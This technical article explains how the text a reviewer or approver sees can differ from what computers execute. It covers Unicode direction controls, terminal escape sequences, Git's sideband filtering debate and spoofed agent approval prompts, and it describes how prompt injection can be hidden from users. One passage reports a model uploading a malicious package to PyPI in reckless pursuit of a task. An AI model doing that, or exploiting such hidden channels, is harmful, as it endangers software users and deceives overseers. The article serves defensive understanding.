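# When the reviewer's screen does not show what will run: display deception in code review and AI agent approval

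## How stored text becomes what a reviewer sees

Display deception means preparing text that looks like one thing to the person who approves it but does something else when a computer acts on it. It matters wherever a person has to approve something before it is used. The maintainer of a software project reads a proposed change before accepting it. An administrator reads a command before running it. Someone working with a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on the user's machine, reads a short prompt before clicking "allow". From here on, "artifact" refers to anything that needs this kind of approval, including the change, the command and the agent's proposed action.

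Computers store text as numbers, and software called a renderer turns those numbers into the picture a reviewer sees. Compilers, command shells and AI agents work directly from the numbers. This difference usually doesn't matter, because renderers are designed to show the text faithfully, but it causes problems when they don't. Following a single line of code through the machine helps show where these exceptions come from.

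### One line, two paths

Take this line of Python:

`total = 10 # café`

On disk, the line is a row of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. An encoding is the rule for grouping bytes into code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. The most common encoding is UTF-8. *Trojan Source*, a paper by Boucher and Anderson on reordering the display of source code, reports that 97 percent of the ten million most visited websites used UTF-8 in 2021. In UTF-8, the example's plain letters, digits, signs and spaces take one byte each and the é takes two, so the line's 17 code points take up 18 bytes.

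The renderer then looks up each character, carries out any control characters and draws the rest as glyphs, which are shapes from the current font. Control characters also have code points, but many have no shape. They are layout instructions, such as starting a new line or running the following text from right to left, as Hebrew and Arabic require.

Displaying stored text loses some of its information. A display instruction affects what appears on the screen but is not itself visible. Different code points can also produce the same shape. Unicode had 143,859 characters in 154 scripts when Boucher and Anderson wrote, and many of them look alike. The é above can also be stored as a plain e followed by a separate accent, which makes the line one code point longer but should not change its appearance.

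The Python interpreter starts from the same bytes, but it groups the code points into tokens, the words and punctuation of the programming language. Here the tokens are a name, an equals sign and a number. The interpreter discards everything from the # onward as a comment, works out how the tokens fit together, and stores the value 10 under the name `total`. Fonts do not affect this parsing. Layout instructions mostly do not either, because compilers and interpreters do not typically carry out formatting controls before they parse, as Boucher and Anderson note. A shell similarly splits a command into a program name and its arguments. A language model also processes text as tokens, but these are numbered fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and a character with no glyph can reach the model as readily as a letter can.

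### Where the paths part

A renderer and a parser can differ on where a line ends, because Unicode has several characters that can end a line and software varies in which of them it recognizes. In many languages a comment runs to the end of its line, so this difference can change which text is treated as code. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), the Unicode Consortium's Technical Standard #55, gives the example of a short C program. On the screen, a comment announces a check of the inputs, and the next line performs it, leaving the function early if a needed value is missing. The editor recognizes the character between the two lines as a line ending, but the C compiler does not, so it reads both lines as one comment and the compiled program has no check.

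Their second example, in the language Ada, has the opposite mismatch. The editor shows one line where the compiler reads two, so the end of an apparent comment is live code that does exactly what the comment warns against. Syntax highlighting is unlikely to help in either case, because the editor colors the code according to its own line breaks. Leroy and Davis recommend that languages and editors support the same set of line endings.

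The standard defines the basic problem as two different lines of code in memory having the same, or a confusingly similar, appearance on the screen. For the purposes of approval the definition needs a second half, which the standard's examples all supply: the two artifacts display alike but execute differently. In symbols, if *R(a)* is what the renderer shows for artifact *a* and *X(a)* is what happens when a machine acts on it, display deception needs a pair for which

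*R(a)* ≈ *R(b)* and *X(a)* ≠ *X(b)*.

The reviewer approves the artifact believing it is *b*, but *a* runs. Often *b* is only the program the reviewer thinks is on the screen and does not exist as a file.

The two spellings of "café" meet only the first of the two conditions, because the word is in a comment, which the interpreter ignores. If it were a variable name, the two spellings could count as different variables, which is why Leroy and Davis recommend that languages convert equivalent spellings to one form before comparing names.

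No text is deceptive by itself, because *R* and *X* belong to particular pieces of software, and two texts that look identical in one font, window or editor may look different in another. The definition also covers missing content, since a file whose last lines lie beyond the edge of the window looks the same as a shorter file without them. The definition does not depend on motive. Authors can misread their own code for the same reasons that a reviewer can, and Leroy and Davis count this among the problems to solve.

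### Three screens

Most approvals of code and commands happen on one of three kinds of screen, and each kind displays the stored text with different changes.

A terminal is the window in which a user types commands and programs print their results. It interprets more than the other two. Some of the characters a program prints form control sequences, which the terminal carries out instead of displaying. These can change the text color, move the cursor or erase a line. A progress bar uses them to redraw itself in place. If the same output goes to a file, the file contains every version of the bar and the control sequences between them, while the screen shows only the last version. Someone who reads a log in a terminal therefore sees what is left after the terminal has carried out the log's control sequences.

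A diff shows the lines that a proposed change adds and removes, usually with a few unchanged lines around them, so that reviewers do not have to reread a whole project to check a small correction. Review sites commonly also collapse very large files until the reviewer asks to see them. The browser or editor then displays the remaining text using its own rules for line breaks, fonts and writing direction. Those rules suit prose, but source code has a stricter structure, and a display that ignores this structure can show parts of a line in a different order from the one the parser uses.

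An approval dialog is the prompt in which an agent asks a person to allow an action. It is the smallest of the three displays and leaves out the most. It may show a command but not the contents of the script it runs, a description instead of the command, or only the first part of a long text. Many coding agents run inside a terminal, so the way the terminal displays text also affects their dialogs.

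Dialogs had display faults long before agents used them. Mozilla's *Download filename spoofing with RTL override* (2009) describes a Firefox download window whose title bar and body could show different names for the same file. This happened when the stored name contained a direction control, an invisible character that changes the order in which text appears. A user could have run a program while expecting to open a harmless document. Mozilla rated the impact low and fixed the fault in Firefox 3.0.15 and 3.5.4.

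### Deceptive display and the overlooked mistake

Reviewers also approve harmful code that the screen shows accurately. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), the computer scientist David Wheeler groups this code with code that the screen misrepresents as "maliciously misleading code", meaning code designed to appear correct while doing something malicious. It can use formatting, such as text that looks like a comment but is not, or text indented so far that some editors will not show it. It can also rely on common mistakes, such as typing = (which sets a value in C) instead of == (which compares two values).

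The practical reason to distinguish misleading formatting from familiar slips is that their remedies differ. For misleading formatting, Wheeler proposes automatically reformatting the code before anyone reads it. For familiar slips, he proposes training reviewers and using tools that highlight or forbid confusing constructs. A better renderer does not help a reviewer who overlooks a wrong operator that is plainly visible. In 2003, an attacker tried to insert a single = where == belonged in the Linux source code, hoping reviewers would overlook it.

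A later study gives some idea of the mix. Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, went through 40 entries to a 2004 programming contest whose object was to write a vote counter that looked honest and miscounted. He could sort 25 of them into five kinds:

| How the entry misled its reader | Entries |
|---|---|
| Misuse of C's text-substitution feature (macros) | 9 |
| A letter confused with a digit, such as l with 1 | 7 |
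| Reading or writing outside the proper memory area | 5 |
| Live code hidden in a comment | 2 |
| = confused with == | 2 |

Of the 25 entries, only the nine that use letter-and-digit swaps or hidden code depend on how the text is displayed, and a font that separates l from 1 would expose some of those. In the other 16, the malicious code was visible. One further entry, outside the five kinds, tested twice for a lowercase n instead of testing for both n and N. Visible code was still not easy to catch. Wheeler found some of the faults hard to locate even though he knew that every program was malicious and had the organizers' hints. For four entries, the organizers' own explanations were wrong, misleading or missing the attack code.

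He also found that five simple countermeasures, including compiler warnings and a ban on easily confused letters in names, detected 30 of the 40 entries. He acknowledges that he chose the countermeasures after studying the entries, so the figure shows what is possible but doesn't predict how well they would work on unseen code.

Display deception is thus the narrower category. When *Trojan Source* appeared, Wheeler called it a special case of this older kind of code, in a message that Josh Bressers (2021) quoted on the oss-sec security mailing list. Both differ from obfuscated code, which is openly hard to read and which a reviewer can reject for that reason alone. Misleading code, as Wheeler put it in the same discussion, is "easy to understand WRONGLY". Its author has to make a program do a specific wrong thing while appearing to do the right one. This is difficult in ordinary misleading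 code because the same visible characters must do both. A deceptive display makes it easier because the characters the reviewer sees no longer have to match the ones the machine acts on.

### Early cases

The first well-known cases involved file names and web addresses. In May 2000 the Love Letter worm spread as an email attachment named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. The .vbs ending marked it as a script that Windows would run. But Windows hid the endings of familiar file types by default, so the name appeared to end in .TXT, like that of a plain text file. By May 8 more than 650 sites had reported over 500,000 affected systems to CERT/CC (2000), the incident response center at Carnegie Mellon University. The worm also spread through shared folders and chat, so that total doesn't show how many people the file name fooled.

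CERT/CC's *Exploitation of Hidden File Extensions* (2000) explained how to make file extensions visible, but added that a separate setting kept some hidden whatever the user had chosen, including extensions of files that could carry programs. CERT/CC argued that where the extension decides what a file does, users need the "complete and unobfuscated file name" to make an informed decision.

In July 2000 somebody registered the address PayPaI.com, with a capital I in place of the final l, and copied the payment company's pages to it. Avi Rubin, a researcher at AT&T, described the scheme in Risks Digest (2000). PayPal customers received an email about a transfer of $827, with a link to claim it, and the false site sent their passwords to a free email account. Techdirt's *Fake PayPal* noted that the two letters looked exactly the same in the font of its own pages, so readers there could not have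 told the two addresses apart by sight.

Attackers later began using direction controls in file names to disguise programs. Krebs on Security (2011) reported a growing number of email attacks that did this. In one, an executable file that downloaded the Bredolab malware appeared to be a Microsoft Word invoice. Boucher and Anderson afterwards applied the same trick to source code.

### Who supplies the artifact

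In Boucher and Anderson's threat model, the attacker only needs to be able to propose a change to a project or one of its dependencies, or to post sample code where programmers will copy it. Direction controls survive copy and paste in most modern browsers, editors and operating systems. The model assumes that the compiler and the reviewer's computer both work correctly.

Display deception differs from the "trusting trust" attack that Wheeler's dissertation addresses. In that attack, someone corrupts the compiler so that the compiled program no longer matches its source code, and even a careful reading of the source won't reveal the change. Wheeler's remedy checks for this corruption by compiling the compiler's own source code a second time, starting from a different, trusted compiler. A successful check makes reading the source worthwhile, but it doesn't test whether the reviewer's screen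 shows the stored source accurately.

Coding agents give attackers new ways to reach the reviewer. An agent reads web pages, files and the output of other tools, any of which can contain text planted to steer it, a technique called prompt injection. An attacker who compromises a tool or website can then show a user an artifact through an agent the user trusts. Developers test for this, and Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to that time on a prompt injection benchmark from an outside company, Gray Swan. A good score lowers the risk but does not eliminate it.

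The supplier could also be the model acting alone. Anthropic has described an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic attributed its models' conduct in this and related incidents to recklessness in pursuit of a task and a tendency to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. The 2026 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, offer limited reassurance about deliberate deception. Anthropic found no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight when it monitored Claude Mythos 5.1, but OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

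## Terminal control sequences in command output and logs

Text printed to a terminal can alter what is already on the screen, regardless of who supplied it. A new line can contain control sequences that rewrite lines printed a minute earlier, whereas a badly displayed line in a diff normally doesn't affect the lines around it.

### One stream for text and instructions

Terminal programs imitate older hardware, a screen and keyboard connected to a computer by a cable. The cable carried both the characters to draw and the instructions for drawing them, and modern terminals still receive both in a single stream. A control sequence usually begins with a character that marks what follows as an instruction. Programmers often call these ANSI escape sequences, after the American standard that defined many of them.

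A terminal cannot distinguish a program's own text from text the program got elsewhere. When a program lists the files in an archive, for example, the column headings come from the program's author and the file names come from whoever made the archive. If a file name contains a control sequence and the program prints it unchanged, the terminal executes it just as it would one from the program itself.

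| Effect of the sequence | Ordinary use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Color the text | Errors in red | Text in the background color disappears |
| Move the cursor | Progress bars, text editors | New text covers old text |
| Erase a line or the screen | Progress bars | Earlier output vanishes |
| Set the window title | Showing the current folder | The window appears to belong to another task |
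| Make a link | Clickable addresses in build output | The visible words and the destination differ |
| Ask the terminal a question | Finding the cursor's position | The answer can arrive as if the user had typed it |

Unlike the others, the last effect comes from the terminal's reply to a query. The terminal sends this reply through the same channel as keystrokes, and normally the program that sent the query reads it. But if the query was in a file that the user merely displayed, no program is waiting for the reply, and the shell may treat it as typed input.

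The nonprofit MITRE lists the underlying mistake as number 150 in its widely used catalog of software weaknesses. A program makes this mistake when it passes on text from elsewhere without neutralizing the characters that the next program will treat as instructions. *CWE-150* lists consequences that include changed colors, cleared screens, fake prompts and, on some terminals, code execution.

### Misleading the reader and attacking the terminal

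The same unfiltered text can lead to both fake prompts and code execution. A fake prompt can appear even when the terminal moves the cursor and erases text as designed, and it does harm when a person believes it. Code execution usually requires a programming error in the terminal or a feature that its makers should not have included, and it may work without deceiving the user.

Most of the published research concerns attacks on the terminal. The earliest example MITRE cites is a 1994 nuisance program in the hacker magazine *Phrack* that made another user's terminal flash. In February 2003, the security researcher H D Moore described a more serious problem in "Terminal Emulator Security Issues", a paper he posted to the BugTraq mailing list. Some terminals would set their window title to whatever text they received and, on request, send the title back as if the user had typed it. Whoever wrote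 the text could therefore put words on the user's command line.

Most terminal makers have since switched title reporting off, although a few terminals still had it on in 2022. That year the researcher David Leadbeater began an audit of terminal programs that had led to ten vulnerability records by 2023. In one case that MITRE takes from his work, a sequence naming the current folder could make a terminal look up an internet address chosen by the attacker, which leaked information. MITRE notes that interest in these attacks was high in the early 2000s and has returned with language models and new kinds of command-line programs.

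Terminal makers can fix errors of this kind and remove dangerous features, but they can't remove cursor movement, because text editors and progress bars depend on it. Even a terminal with no bugs can therefore display a false log. Solar Designer (2024) pointed out in *escaping terminal control characters*, on the oss-sec mailing list, that a terminal without any of the truly dangerous commands will still replace an earlier message with a different one if the text contains the control sequences to do so.

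Logs are particularly exposed because they store text from strangers, such as the user name in a failed login or the address in a web request. The known cases in MITRE's entry include programs that wrote terminal sequences to their logs unfiltered, and one case in which control characters hid information from anyone who read the log with ordinary Unix tools. A Java coding standard that MITRE cites includes the rule "Do not log unsanitized user input".

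### Server messages in Git

Git, the program that most software projects use to store and exchange code, had this weakness for years. When a user copies a project from a server, or fetches or sends changes, the server returns progress and error messages over the sideband channel. Git prints these messages in the user's terminal, prefixed with "remote:", and it used to print their contents unfiltered. According to *CVE-2024-52005 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, a malicious server could use this to hide or misrepresent information, or to mislead the user into running untrusted scripts.

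The "remote:" label marks text that the server wrote. A message that can move the cursor or erase text can also remove the label, making the server's text look like Git's own. Phillip Wood, who reviewed the proposed fix, wrote that this was confusing at best, and that at worst a user might run a malicious command because they believed the local copy of Git had suggested it.

GitHub scored the flaw 7.5 out of 10 (high). The score reflects an attack that is difficult and requires the user's active involvement but, if successful, seriously damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. It estimates the possible harm if the deception works and doesn't measure how often users would fall for it.

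Johannes Schindelin, who maintains Git for Windows, proposed the fix in *Sanitize sideband channel messages* (2025). It replaces every control character except tabs and line breaks with a caret followed by the character whose number is 64 higher. For example, the character that rings the terminal's bell is number 7, and 7 + 64 = 71 is the number of the letter G, so the user sees ^G. Once the filter has replaced the opening character of a control sequence, the terminal prints the rest of the sequence as ordinary text. The output is ugly, but the user can see that the server sent something odd, and where.

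Wood found that adding 64 fails for the delete character, number 127, because the result, 191, is not a valid byte on its own in UTF-8. He suggested printing ^? instead. He also wanted the accompanying test to compare the whole output with the expected text. As written, the test only checked that no red text appeared, so it would also have passed if a typo had kept it from producing any red text.

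Schindelin made an exception for color. Some servers print their error messages in color so that users notice them, and he thought color was highly unlikely to be essential to an attack that misleads people. His filter lets a sequence through only if it has the exact form of a color instruction. This still allows a server to hide text by giving it the same color as its background. Users could change the default with a new setting, either to let every sequence through or to mask color as well.

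### The case against filtering

The Git security list received the report and the patches in early November 2024. With one exception, its reviewers did not want the patches in the coordinated security release of January 14, 2025, because too many setups might depend on control sequences from the server. Git for Windows included them anyway, in version 2.47.1(2). On the day of the release, Schindelin sent the patches to Git's public mailing list.

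The first long reply came from brian m. carlson, another Git developer, who did not accept that Git had a vulnerability. He told Schindelin that the same thing happens when someone logs in to an untrusted machine, downloads a page straight to the screen or displays a specially prepared file, and that changing Git would not help in any of these cases. He also expected the filter to break useful output. Many servers run checks on the code a user sends and pass back the results. Cargo, the build tool for the Rust language, erases parts of lines to draw progress bars and makes clickable links. With the filter, users would see stray symbols that appear only when the output comes through Git, a fault that is hard to reproduce and fix. He would have liked the feature when the sideband was first being developed but thought it was now too late.

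Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano, wasn't sure it would have been a good feature even then. He pointed out that a malicious server can print a plain request to open another window and paste in a command, and that some users will do it even with "remote:" in front of the message. He is surely right that no filter prevents this, but the filter protects the information about where a message came from, which a careful user needs in order to refuse a stranger's request. Hamano also disliked all-or-nothing settings because they make users declare complete trust in a server.

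They also disagreed about whether a server could put characters on the user's command line. As far as carlson knew, only title reporting allowed this, and all the major terminals had disabled it. Months later, Schindelin pointed to a sequence that queries the terminal for a color, which he uses to switch his sessions between light and dark. He conceded that many terminals had begun to disable such queries. The terminal's reply normally has a fixed form that the attacker does not control, so it is much less useful for an attack than the title reports of 2003.

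They disagreed mainly about who should do the filtering. Several reviewers wanted to leave it to the terminal makers. Schindelin (2026), in *sideband*, replied that terminals cannot do it, because a sequence that Git meant to send and one that the server slipped in look the same when they arrive. He added that the set of risky sequences grows as terminals gain features, so a fix for any single sequence would not last. For deceptive output, this seems the better argument, because only Git can distinguish the server's text from its own. For title reports and memory errors, carlson's position is stronger, because one fix in the terminal protects users whichever program they run.

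While the discussion stalled, Linux distributors had to decide for themselves. Ondřej Pohořelský, who packages Git at Red Hat, asked the list in January 2025 whether the project considered the flaw a vulnerability, because his company's service agreements required it to act soon. Hamano thought it too early to call the matter settled. In March, *Adds the option to sanitize sideband channel messages* (Pohořelský, 2025) adopted the filter from Git for Windows but left it off by default. AlmaLinux, a free system built to match Red Hat's, carries this patch and a November update, *sideband* (Pohořelský, 2025), which also leaves the filter off by default. For much of 2025, a server's attempt to erase its own label would have appeared as stray symbols on Windows, while a terminal on AlmaLinux would have erased the label.

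In January 2026 Pohořelský told the Git developers that Fedora, CentOS and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had carried the patches for at least half a year, with the filter as an option and a release note explaining it. Jeff King, another Git developer, suggested the same for Git itself, and carlson and Hamano liked the idea. Schindelin called it "security theater", arguing that people who have never heard of the flaw will not switch on the protection. He proposed a compromise of leaving the filter off for now and switching it on in Git 3.0, the next version in which users expect incompatible changes.

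### Git's default since June 2026

In March 2026, Hamano revived the series and sent it out again with a final patch by Schindelin that delayed the strict default until Git 3.0. He then put everything except that patch in the branch where volunteers try out upcoming changes. On May 11, Hamano (2026) announced in *What's cooking in git.git (May 2026, #02)* that the filter would go into the main branch and that he would keep holding back the final patch, so the strict default would not have to wait for Git 3.0. He would consider blocking only the sequences known to be risky if there were huge complaints.

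Git 2.55.0 came out on June 29 with the strict default. According to the release notes in *Git v2.55.0* (Hamano, 2026), Git now mostly disables control sequences from a server, except for color. The new features in the August draft of the Git 2.56 notes do not change this. As of September, Git's *Upcoming breaking changes* had no release date for version 3.0 and no entry for the filter, which no longer has to wait for that version.

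The released version also addresses some of the objections. Git now has separate permissions for color, cursor movement and erasing, and users can set them for each server. A company whose server relays Cargo's progress bars can allow erasing only from that address. Schindelin kept cursor movement and erasing off by default because attackers can use either to hide what they did.

### The libarchive change

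Most other command-line programs have no such filter. libarchive, a software library that reads and writes archive files, was one of the few exceptions, but it lost its filter for a time. Its maintainers accepted a contributor's small change to the way it printed errors, which replaced a function that filtered control characters with one that did not. In the spring of 2024, developers discovered a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression library, and traced it to the same contributor. They then reviewed the contributor's other work, and libarchive's maintainers reversed the change.

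Solar Designer considered the libarchive change minor and of no use for a large-scale attack. He guessed that it might have been an early test of whether a project would accept a contribution that weakened its security. The new line displayed accurately, but to catch the problem, reviewers would have had to notice that one function name had lost the word "safe" and know what that function did. The change was visible, like the mistakes in Wheeler's voting programs, but it removed a protection against deceptive displays.

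By the same account, Linux systems filter control characters inconsistently. The standard tools for listing processes and files filter them, but archive unpackers and package managers mostly don't. Solar Designer thought package managers should add filtering first, because a package's contents are untrusted until its digital signature is verified, and some package managers print text from the package before that check is complete.

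Filtering is not always possible, however. The Unix command `cat` copies a file to its output, and many scripts rely on getting an exact copy. It has an option that makes control characters visible, but a person has to remember to use it.

### Coding agents in the terminal

When a coding agent runs a project's tests, the person may watch the output in a terminal while the model receives it as text. If a control sequence erases a line after it appears, the person sees no trace of it, but the agent can still read it in the stored output. Text planted to steer the agent could reach it this way without the person noticing. Invisible Unicode characters can create the same difference without control sequences. The security firm Trail of Bits reported in 2025 that control sequences in the output of an agent's tools could hide text from the user.

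Control sequences can also alter the approval prompt itself. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own machines, asks for permission before it uses certain tools. According to the security company Mondoo, versions 2026.2.13 through 2026.3.24 copied a tool's title into the prompt without filtering out control sequences, so whoever supplied the tool could change what the user saw in the prompt. The flaw, CVE-2026-35651, also affected the permission logs, so someone who later checked what the user had approved could have seen a false record.

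OpenClaw's published severity is 5.3 out of 10, well below the 7.5 for Git, although false text is arguably worse in a permission prompt than in a progress message. Much of the difference arises because Git's score includes serious damage to the user's system, which would happen only after the user had acted on the false message. OpenClaw's score includes only a limited loss of integrity, which fits the altered display. It would be higher if it also included what a deceived user might then allow.

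Removing the sequences from a dialog can create a new fault. MITRE lists an application that stripped them from a file name before asking the user for access to the file, whose real name still contained them. The prompt therefore displayed the wrong name, potentially that of a different file, so the user could grant access to one file while reading the name of another. In the notation of the previous section, stripping made *R(a)* equal to *R(b)* for two files that the computer still treated as different.

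MITRE added advice on language models to its entry in April 2026, after a suggestion from Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA. It advises developers to neutralize control sequences in a model's output before they reach a terminal, and rates this as highly effective. It also suggests removing the sequences from the model's vocabulary during training, but expects this to be less effective because a model might still assemble a sequence from smaller pieces.

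### What each defense costs

| Defense | Cost to legitimate output | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strip all sequences | Color, links and progress bars disappear | Different texts can look the same, and signs of tampering vanish |
| Show them as visible symbols | Progress bars and links turn into clutter | Readers may learn to ignore the clutter |
| Allow a short list, such as color | Anything not on the list turns into clutter | Allowed sequences can still hide some text |
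| Block a list of known bad sequences | Very little | New or forgotten sequences get through |
| Remove dangerous features from the terminal | A few programs lose functions they use | Cursor movement and erasing still work |

Filtering out control sequences makes progress output harder to read, because it relies on cursor movement. A command or file name in an approval dialog seldom has a legitimate use for control sequences. Displaying them there as visible characters has almost no downside, and it lets the reader see that something is wrong, which stripping them does not.

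Some filters catch only the escape character, which begins most control sequences. This blocks most attacks on the terminal program, but the reader can still be misled because other control characters, such as backspace, also move the cursor. Git's filter masks those too.

A block list disrupts users the least but is the hardest option to keep complete. MITRE warns that such lists are likely to miss at least one harmful input, particularly when the software around them changes. Hamano nevertheless kept one as a fallback in case the strict default broke too much.

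For agents, the position of the filter matters as much as its type. A filter applied just before the text reaches the screen protects the person, but the model still receives the original. If the program escapes the output once and gives that version to both, the person approving the agent's next action can still see a line that someone tried to erase.

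## Direction controls that reorder code on the screen

Control sequences mislead only people who read text in a terminal. Direction controls are part of Unicode, so they also work in browsers, editors and email programs, where most people review code. They leave every stored letter on the screen but can display the letters in a different order from the one the compiler reads.

### Why text needs direction rules

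Unicode stores text in logical order, roughly the order in which a person types it. On the screen, English runs from left to right, and Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. Many lines contain both directions, because numbers in Hebrew and Arabic text usually run left to right, and brand names and technical terms often keep their Latin letters. The Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, an annex to the Unicode Standard, gives the rules for laying out such lines (Unicode Consortium, 2026). The current version, for Unicode 18.0, dates from September 2026.

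The algorithm starts from the type of each character. Letters have a strong direction of their own, most digits have a weak one, and spaces and most punctuation marks are neutral and take their direction from their neighbors. From these types the algorithm works out a level for every character. Text at an even level runs left to right, and text at an odd level runs right to left. The annex explains this with capital letters in place of Hebrew or Arabic ones, so that people who read neither can follow:

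Stored: `car is THE CAR in arabic`

Shown: `car is RAC EHT in arabic`

The seven characters of THE CAR, including the space, are at level 1, so they appear in reverse. Everything else is at level 0.

Neutral characters at the edge of a quotation cause trouble. In another of the annex's examples, an English sentence quotes somebody shouting in Arabic:

Stored: `he said "I NEED WATER!", and expired.`

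Shown: `he said "RETAW DEEN I!", and expired.`

The exclamation mark belongs at the end of the Arabic, which is on the left. But it lies between an Arabic letter and English text, so the algorithm gives it the direction of the English sentence. The writer can correct this by adding an invisible right-to-left mark after it. Direction controls exist for repairs of this sort, and there are four kinds:

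| Kind | Effect | Needs a closing character |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | Acts like an invisible letter with a direction | No |
| Embedding | Sets the direction of a stretch of text, which still influences the text around it | Yes |
| Override | Forces every character in a stretch to run one way | Yes |
| Isolate | Sets the direction of a stretch and seals it off from its surroundings | Yes |

Unicode 6.3 added isolates after embeddings proved to disturb the surrounding text too much. The Unicode Consortium recommends isolates for new documents and advises writers to avoid overrides where they can because of the security risk. No control affects text beyond its paragraph, which in source code is normally a single line.

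### Why the compiler reads a different order

According to the annex, direction controls should affect only display order, and software should ignore them when it compares or parses text. A compiler that reads the characters in logical order and an editor that rearranges them on screen therefore both follow the standard.

Most languages treat a direction control in the middle of code as a syntax error, but accept it inside comments and strings. They accept it in comments because the compiler discards them, and in strings, the quoted text that a program stores or prints, because a program may need to print Hebrew. The bidirectional algorithm treats the quotation marks, slashes and asterisks that mark the ends of strings and comments as ordinary punctuation, so a control inside a comment can change where code outside the comment appears on the same line.

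A random rearrangement would leave an obvious mess. Boucher and Anderson showed that the rearranged line can also be valid code, so the reviewer reads a sensible program that differs from the stored one. They described three effects:

| Effect | What the reader sees | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| Early return | A comment that happens to contain the word "return", then the body of a function | The function stops at "return", and the body never runs |
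| Commenting-out | A check, such as a test for administrator rights | No check, because its text is part of a comment |
| Stretched string | A comparison with a short word, followed by a comment | A comparison with a longer string that includes the apparent comment |

In the paper's early-return example, a Python program starts with a bank balance of 100. The screen shows a function subtracting 50, but the function ends before the subtraction, so the balance stays at 100. In the commenting-out example, written in C, the user is not an administrator, so the visible check should prevent the program from printing anything. The program greets the user as an administrator anyway. In the stretched-string example, written in JavaScript, the program appears to compare the user's access level, which is "user", with the string "user". The stored string is longer than it looks on the screen, so the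 two don't match and the program treats the user as an administrator.

All three effects obscure which text runs and which does not. They also change little on the line. A reviewer would have no reason to suspect a documented function, a rights check or a comparison followed by a comment.

### What the tests found

Boucher and Anderson built working examples in 12 languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, assembly and Solidity (used for Ethereum contracts). The test programs looked as if they would print nothing, but printed "You are an admin." when run. Commenting-out worked in all 12 with code that looked normal for the language. Early return looked normal in only four (Python, SQL, assembly and Solidity). In the other eight, the comment needed an odd-looking ending that an attentive reviewer might question. The results were the same in UTF-8, a Chinese encoding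 and an Israeli encoding.

Solidity's compiler was the only one of the 12 that already had a defense. It rejected embeddings and overrides but not isolates, which made the defense useless. Any list of known bad characters can fail by leaving one out, and Git's developers had to weigh the same weakness for terminal sequences.

Editors and code-hosting sites differed more than compilers in how they handled the controls. In October 2021 Boucher and Anderson opened their examples in ten editors and on three code-hosting sites, using Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. Visual Studio Code and Atom showed the misleading version on all three systems. Sublime Text did not apply the controls, and IntelliJ displayed them as visible characters. Eclipse garbled the text on Windows but showed the misleading version on the other two systems. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket all showed the misleading version in Chrome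 and Firefox. Safari also put the text in the wrong order, but not the order the attack intended. Two reviewers using different browsers could therefore have seen different code for the same change.

Many editors color comments differently from code, which can expose the trick. Russ Cox, who led the Go programming language at the time, made this point in his blog post *On “Trojan Source” Attacks* (2021), repeating a Hacker News remark that any editor that colors comments is enough to expose the paper's examples. Boucher and Anderson found that some examples produced strange colors in some editors, but they expected most developers not to notice, let alone investigate. They had the same doubt about another clue, the cursor jumping around as someone moves it through a reordered line. They did not test either guess on actual reviewers.

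Even an attentive reviewer cannot rely on syntax highlighting to reveal every reordering. Davis, Leroy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing*, a proposal to the Unicode Consortium, that reordering can swap two strings on a line. Both strings have the same color before and after the swap, so correct highlighting does not reveal it.

### The search for real attacks

Before publication, Boucher and Anderson wanted to know whether anyone was already using the technique. On their behalf, GitHub searched all the public commits (recorded sets of changes) containing source code that it had received from January to mid-October 2021. It looked for unterminated controls, which a comment or string opens but does not close. Of more than 1 billion commits, 7,444 matched, or about seven in a million. The matching commits led to 2,096 different files that were still public.

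Nearly all the matches (98.8 percent) were false positives. They included controls at the start of file paths, badly formed strings in right-to-left languages, and patterns for formatting local dates or numbers. Boucher and Anderson suspect that most came from programming tools that insert controls automatically without closing them.

The remaining 1.2 percent used techniques similar to those in the paper. That is about 25 files or 90 commits, depending on which count the percentage refers to. They included a security tool's example of the trick it detects, JavaScript made hard to read with direction controls, and programs for disguising file names. Two were from organizations that had received the confidential report and tried the technique in public before the agreed date. None of the cases the paper describes was an attack hidden in somebody else's project. Volunteers from the Rust project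 also searched everything ever submitted to Rust's public package collection and found no sign of exploitation.

This is good evidence that the technique was rare in public code before November 2021. It does not cover private code or what attackers did after the paper explained the method. The search also covered only unterminated controls, but code can appear out of order without them.

Having compilers reject such code would interrupt very few people. Although 98.8 percent of the commits stopped would be false positives, the check would stop only seven commits in a million. Boucher and Anderson also say their result does not predict many false alarms in practice. However, the interruptions would fall mostly on people who write in right-to-left languages, which an average over all of GitHub does not show.

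### Ninety-nine days

Boucher and Anderson sent the first confidential reports on July 25, 2021, and gave recipients until November 1, 99 days later, to prepare fixes. They contacted 19 companies and organizations that maintained compilers, editors or code-hosting sites. All confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to a patch. Eleven ran programs that pay for reports of security flaws, and five of those paid an average of $2,246.40.

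Some recipients immediately closed the report as harmless. Boucher and Anderson noticed that this tended to happen when a flaw did not fit a familiar, easily demonstrated pattern. Reports worked best when they named one of the recipient's own products as at risk. Bringing in CERT/CC also helped. It accepted the case on September 9, gave the recipients a shared place for discussion and added three more vendors. On October 18, two weeks before the deadline, the security teams of 21 operating systems received the details.

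*Talking Trojan* (2022), a follow-up study by Boucher and Anderson, treats the episode as a natural experiment, since one flaw affected many kinds of firms and nonprofits at the same time. It compares firms with nonprofits, and firms that handled the report themselves with those that outsourced the job. It warns that commercially sponsored bounty programs and disclosure platforms that serve many vendors have "a potentially dangerous misalignment of incentives". Bounty programs are designed for one reporter and one company, so they are poorly suited to a flaw that no single company is responsible for.

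### A disputed vulnerability record

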